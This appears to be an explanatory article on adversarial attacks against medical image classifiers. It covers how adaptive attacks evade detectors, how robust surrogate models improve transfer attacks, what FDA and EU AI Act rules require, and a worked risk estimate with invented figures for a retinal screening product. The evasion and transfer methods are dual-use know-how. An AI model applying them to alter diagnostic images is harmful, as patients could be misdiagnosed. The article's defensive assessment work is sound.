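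*Independent confirmation* is especially useful if the hospital chooses cases at random. Suppose an attacker hides disease in 20 photographs and a specialist at another clinic rereads 10% of all negative results. The chance that the specialist rereads at least one of the 20 is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. An attacker who knows about the policy can't avoid the check without knowing which photographs the hospital will pick.

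### A detector before and after an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a vendor who changes a defence after testing it needs a new adaptive test. Carlini and colleagues think tests with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence are of very limited use. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives good reason for this view by describing successful attacks on thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers looked for reasons why the original tests might have missed a weakness, then built an attack around that weakness. They don't claim that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

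Medical detectors have the same problem. Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, tested six detectors on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Most caught ordinary attacks almost perfectly, because those attacks push the values inside the network far outside their normal range. The researchers then designed an attack that also kept these values close to normal. The table gives the results for one detector on retinal photographs.

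| Measure | Attacker unaware of the detector | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's AUC | 0.990 | 0.742 |
| Altered photographs caught, if the detector also flags 10% of normal ones | 96.8% | 20.5% |

A vendor who reported only the first column would badly mislead readers, because the detector flagged the adaptive attacker's altered photographs only about twice as often as normal ones.

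Another detector's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.064, which means it scored the altered photographs as more normal than real ones. The vendor could respond by also flagging photographs that score as too normal, but an attacker who learned of this could alter photographs to score in the middle of the range.

Yao and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the network's design but not its weights, with a budget four times as large. The first detector's AUC fell from 0.987 to 0.780, but avoiding the detector also reduced the attack's success against the classifier from 83.2% to 68.2%. A detector can therefore be worth having even if attackers can often avoid it, as long as the clinic can handle the false alarms. Flagging 10% of normal photographs would produce about 750 false alarms a year in the clinic with 7,500 patients.

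*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for X-rays, MRI scans and retinal photographs. It adds random noise to an image and checks how the model's predictions change. Before relying on it, an assessor should find out how it performs against an attacker who knows about the noise.

### Robust models as better surrogates

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst change within the budget:

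$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. This defence doesn't depend on a secret, but it often makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. In Fenaux and colleagues' collection, without an attack, undefended models for ImageNet photographs were 75.78% accurate and defended ones were 71.66% accurate. These were different networks, so the defence may not explain the whole gap.

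Their figures allow a rough estimate of when such a defence is worthwhile. The most damaging attack raised the undefended models' error rate from 24.22% to 71.09%, and the defended models' from 28.34% to 36.49%. If a share $p$ of all images were under attack, the two groups would make equally many errors when

$$24.22 + 46.87p = 28.34 + 8.15p,$$

so $p$ would be about 11%. Below that, the defended models would make more errors in total. A hospital may still prefer them if the errors an attacker causes are much more harmful than ordinary ones, but few clinics would expect anyone to alter one image in nine.

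Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found another drawback. They trained 36 networks to resist attacks and compared some of them with ordinary versions, as surrogates and as targets. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on altered everyday photographs, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

| Surrogate | Robust target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
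| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust models resisted attacks built on ordinary surrogate models fairly well but did very badly against attacks built on other robust models. This happened whether the two models were both convolutional networks, both transformers, or one of each. Awad and colleagues worry that a developer who strengthens one model may also give attackers a better tool against other developers' models.

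The perturbation budget of 16 out of 255 brightness levels was large, and robust targets may do better under a smaller one. Fenaux and colleagues used a quarter of that budget on the same kind of photographs. In the attack shown in their earlier table, a defended surrogate raised the error rate by 8.07 percentage points for defended targets and 10.62 for ordinary ones. They also found that ordinary surrogates worked much better than defended ones against ordinary targets, whereas Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates worked better against both kinds of target.

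Across the studies, a robust surrogate is the better choice against a robust target, but many earlier tests used only ordinary surrogates. On Fenaux and colleagues' smaller photographs, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate lowered the defended models' accuracy by 4.61 points, while the best from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19. A vendor who claims that adversarial training protects its model should therefore show results for attacks from both kinds of surrogate. If another company publishes a robust medical model, the vendor should also test against attacks built on that model.

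### What US and EU rules require

The main US document is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which the Food and Drug Administration issued on 3 February 2026 to replace a June 2025 version. It is final but not binding, and covers security design, labelling, and the documents a manufacturer should submit before selling a device. According to the trade magazine 24x7, it also addresses duties under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding. That section applies to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers of these devices must have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale and provide a list of software components. An assessor should ask whether the list includes the model's backbone, because weights may not count as software.

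The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the agency's January 2025 draft, which lists data poisoning and model evasion among its examples of security threats. As of April 2026, the FDA still planned a final version, according to MedTech Dive, and had put it on the second of its two priority lists. An assessor should check whether the final version has since appeared, and shouldn't treat the draft as a requirement.

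A third document matters if a vendor has to replace a model after a leak. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025) explains how a manufacturer can get certain changes to an AI device approved in advance. A new backbone may be too large a change for such a plan, so a vendor that relies on secrecy should ask the agency before it needs a new backbone.

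Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, so a vendor can't keep that secret.

Article 15 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or specify how much the test attacker should know. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover a clinician who alters images of their own patients. A vendor could therefore meet a narrow reading of the rule without testing for the insider attacks that most worry the hospital.

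These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date should apply to AI that is part of a medical device needing outside certification. The EU is also revising its medical-device law, so vendors should confirm the date with a lawyer.

### A plan for a screening product

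Suppose a vendor sells a retinal screening product with a backbone that it trained on private photographs and has never published. A hospital wants to know which defences to pay for. The software from Shapira and colleagues ranks attacks by their feasibility, published success rates and likely impact, and the hospital can do something similar by hand:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{chance of an attempt} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{harm if every attempt works}.$$

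In this example, an unnecessary referral counts as 1 point of harm and a missed case of disease as 10. All the figures are invented. Nobody has good data on the chance of an attempt, but the vendor can measure the success rates, using a worst-case test for the engineer and realistic tests for the other two.

| Attacker | Aim | Chance of an attempt per year | Success rate | Harm if every attempt works | Expected harm |
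|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing clinician | Refer 200 healthy patients | 2% | 20% | 200 | 0.80 |
| Outside intruder | Hide disease in 100 patients | 0.5% | 10% | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Vendor engineer | Hide disease in 500 patients | 0.02% | 95% | 5,000 | 0.95 |

The total is 2.25, and the engineer accounts for the largest share despite being the least likely to attack. The hospital might first ask how the vendor controls access to its server.

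Then a former employee posts the backbone online. The clinician and the intruder can now build much better surrogates. The clinician is also slightly more likely to try, because the work has become easier. The intruder is no more likely to try than before, because they still have to break into the hospital first. Nothing changes for the engineer, who already had the weights.

| Attacker | Chance of an attempt per year | Success rate | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
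|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing clinician | 3% | 70% | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Outside intruder | 0.5% | 60% | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Vendor engineer | 0.02% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total | | | 2.25 | 8.15 |

The total is 3.6 times as high, and the engineer now ranks last instead of first. The hospital considers two defences. Signing images in the camera would stop 90% of the clinician's and intruder's successes but none of the engineer's, because the engineer can act after the server has checked the signature. The other is to have an outside specialist reread a random 10% of all photographs and correct any wrong answers. The hospital would stop the attack after the specialist found ten wrong answers, which would take about 100 wrong answers overall. It can't stop at the first one because the model also makes ordinary mistakes.

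| Attacker | No new defence | Signed images | Random rereading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing clinician | 4.20 | 0.42 | 2.70 | 0.38 |
| Outside intruder | 3.00 | 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.27 |
| Vendor engineer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Total | 8.15 | 1.67 | 5.58 | 0.83 |

Rereading hardly helps against the intruder, whose 60 wrong answers are too few to reach the hospital's limit. It helps most against the engineer, whose attack would otherwise affect 475 patients. The table omits query limits because none of these three attackers needs to query the product.

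The vendor might prefer to train a new secret backbone. If that restored the original success rates and the original chance that the clinician attempts an attack, the total would return to 2.25. Signing the images would reduce the total to 1.67 even if the vendor kept using the leaked backbone, and most of that benefit would remain after another leak.

The hospital should also check whether different guesses would change the decision. Signing reduces expected harm by 6.48 and rereading by 2.57. Rereading would become the better first purchase only if the engineer were more than six times as likely to attack as the hospital assumed, or if signing cost much more. A hospital that can't replace its cameras for several years might have to start with rereading.
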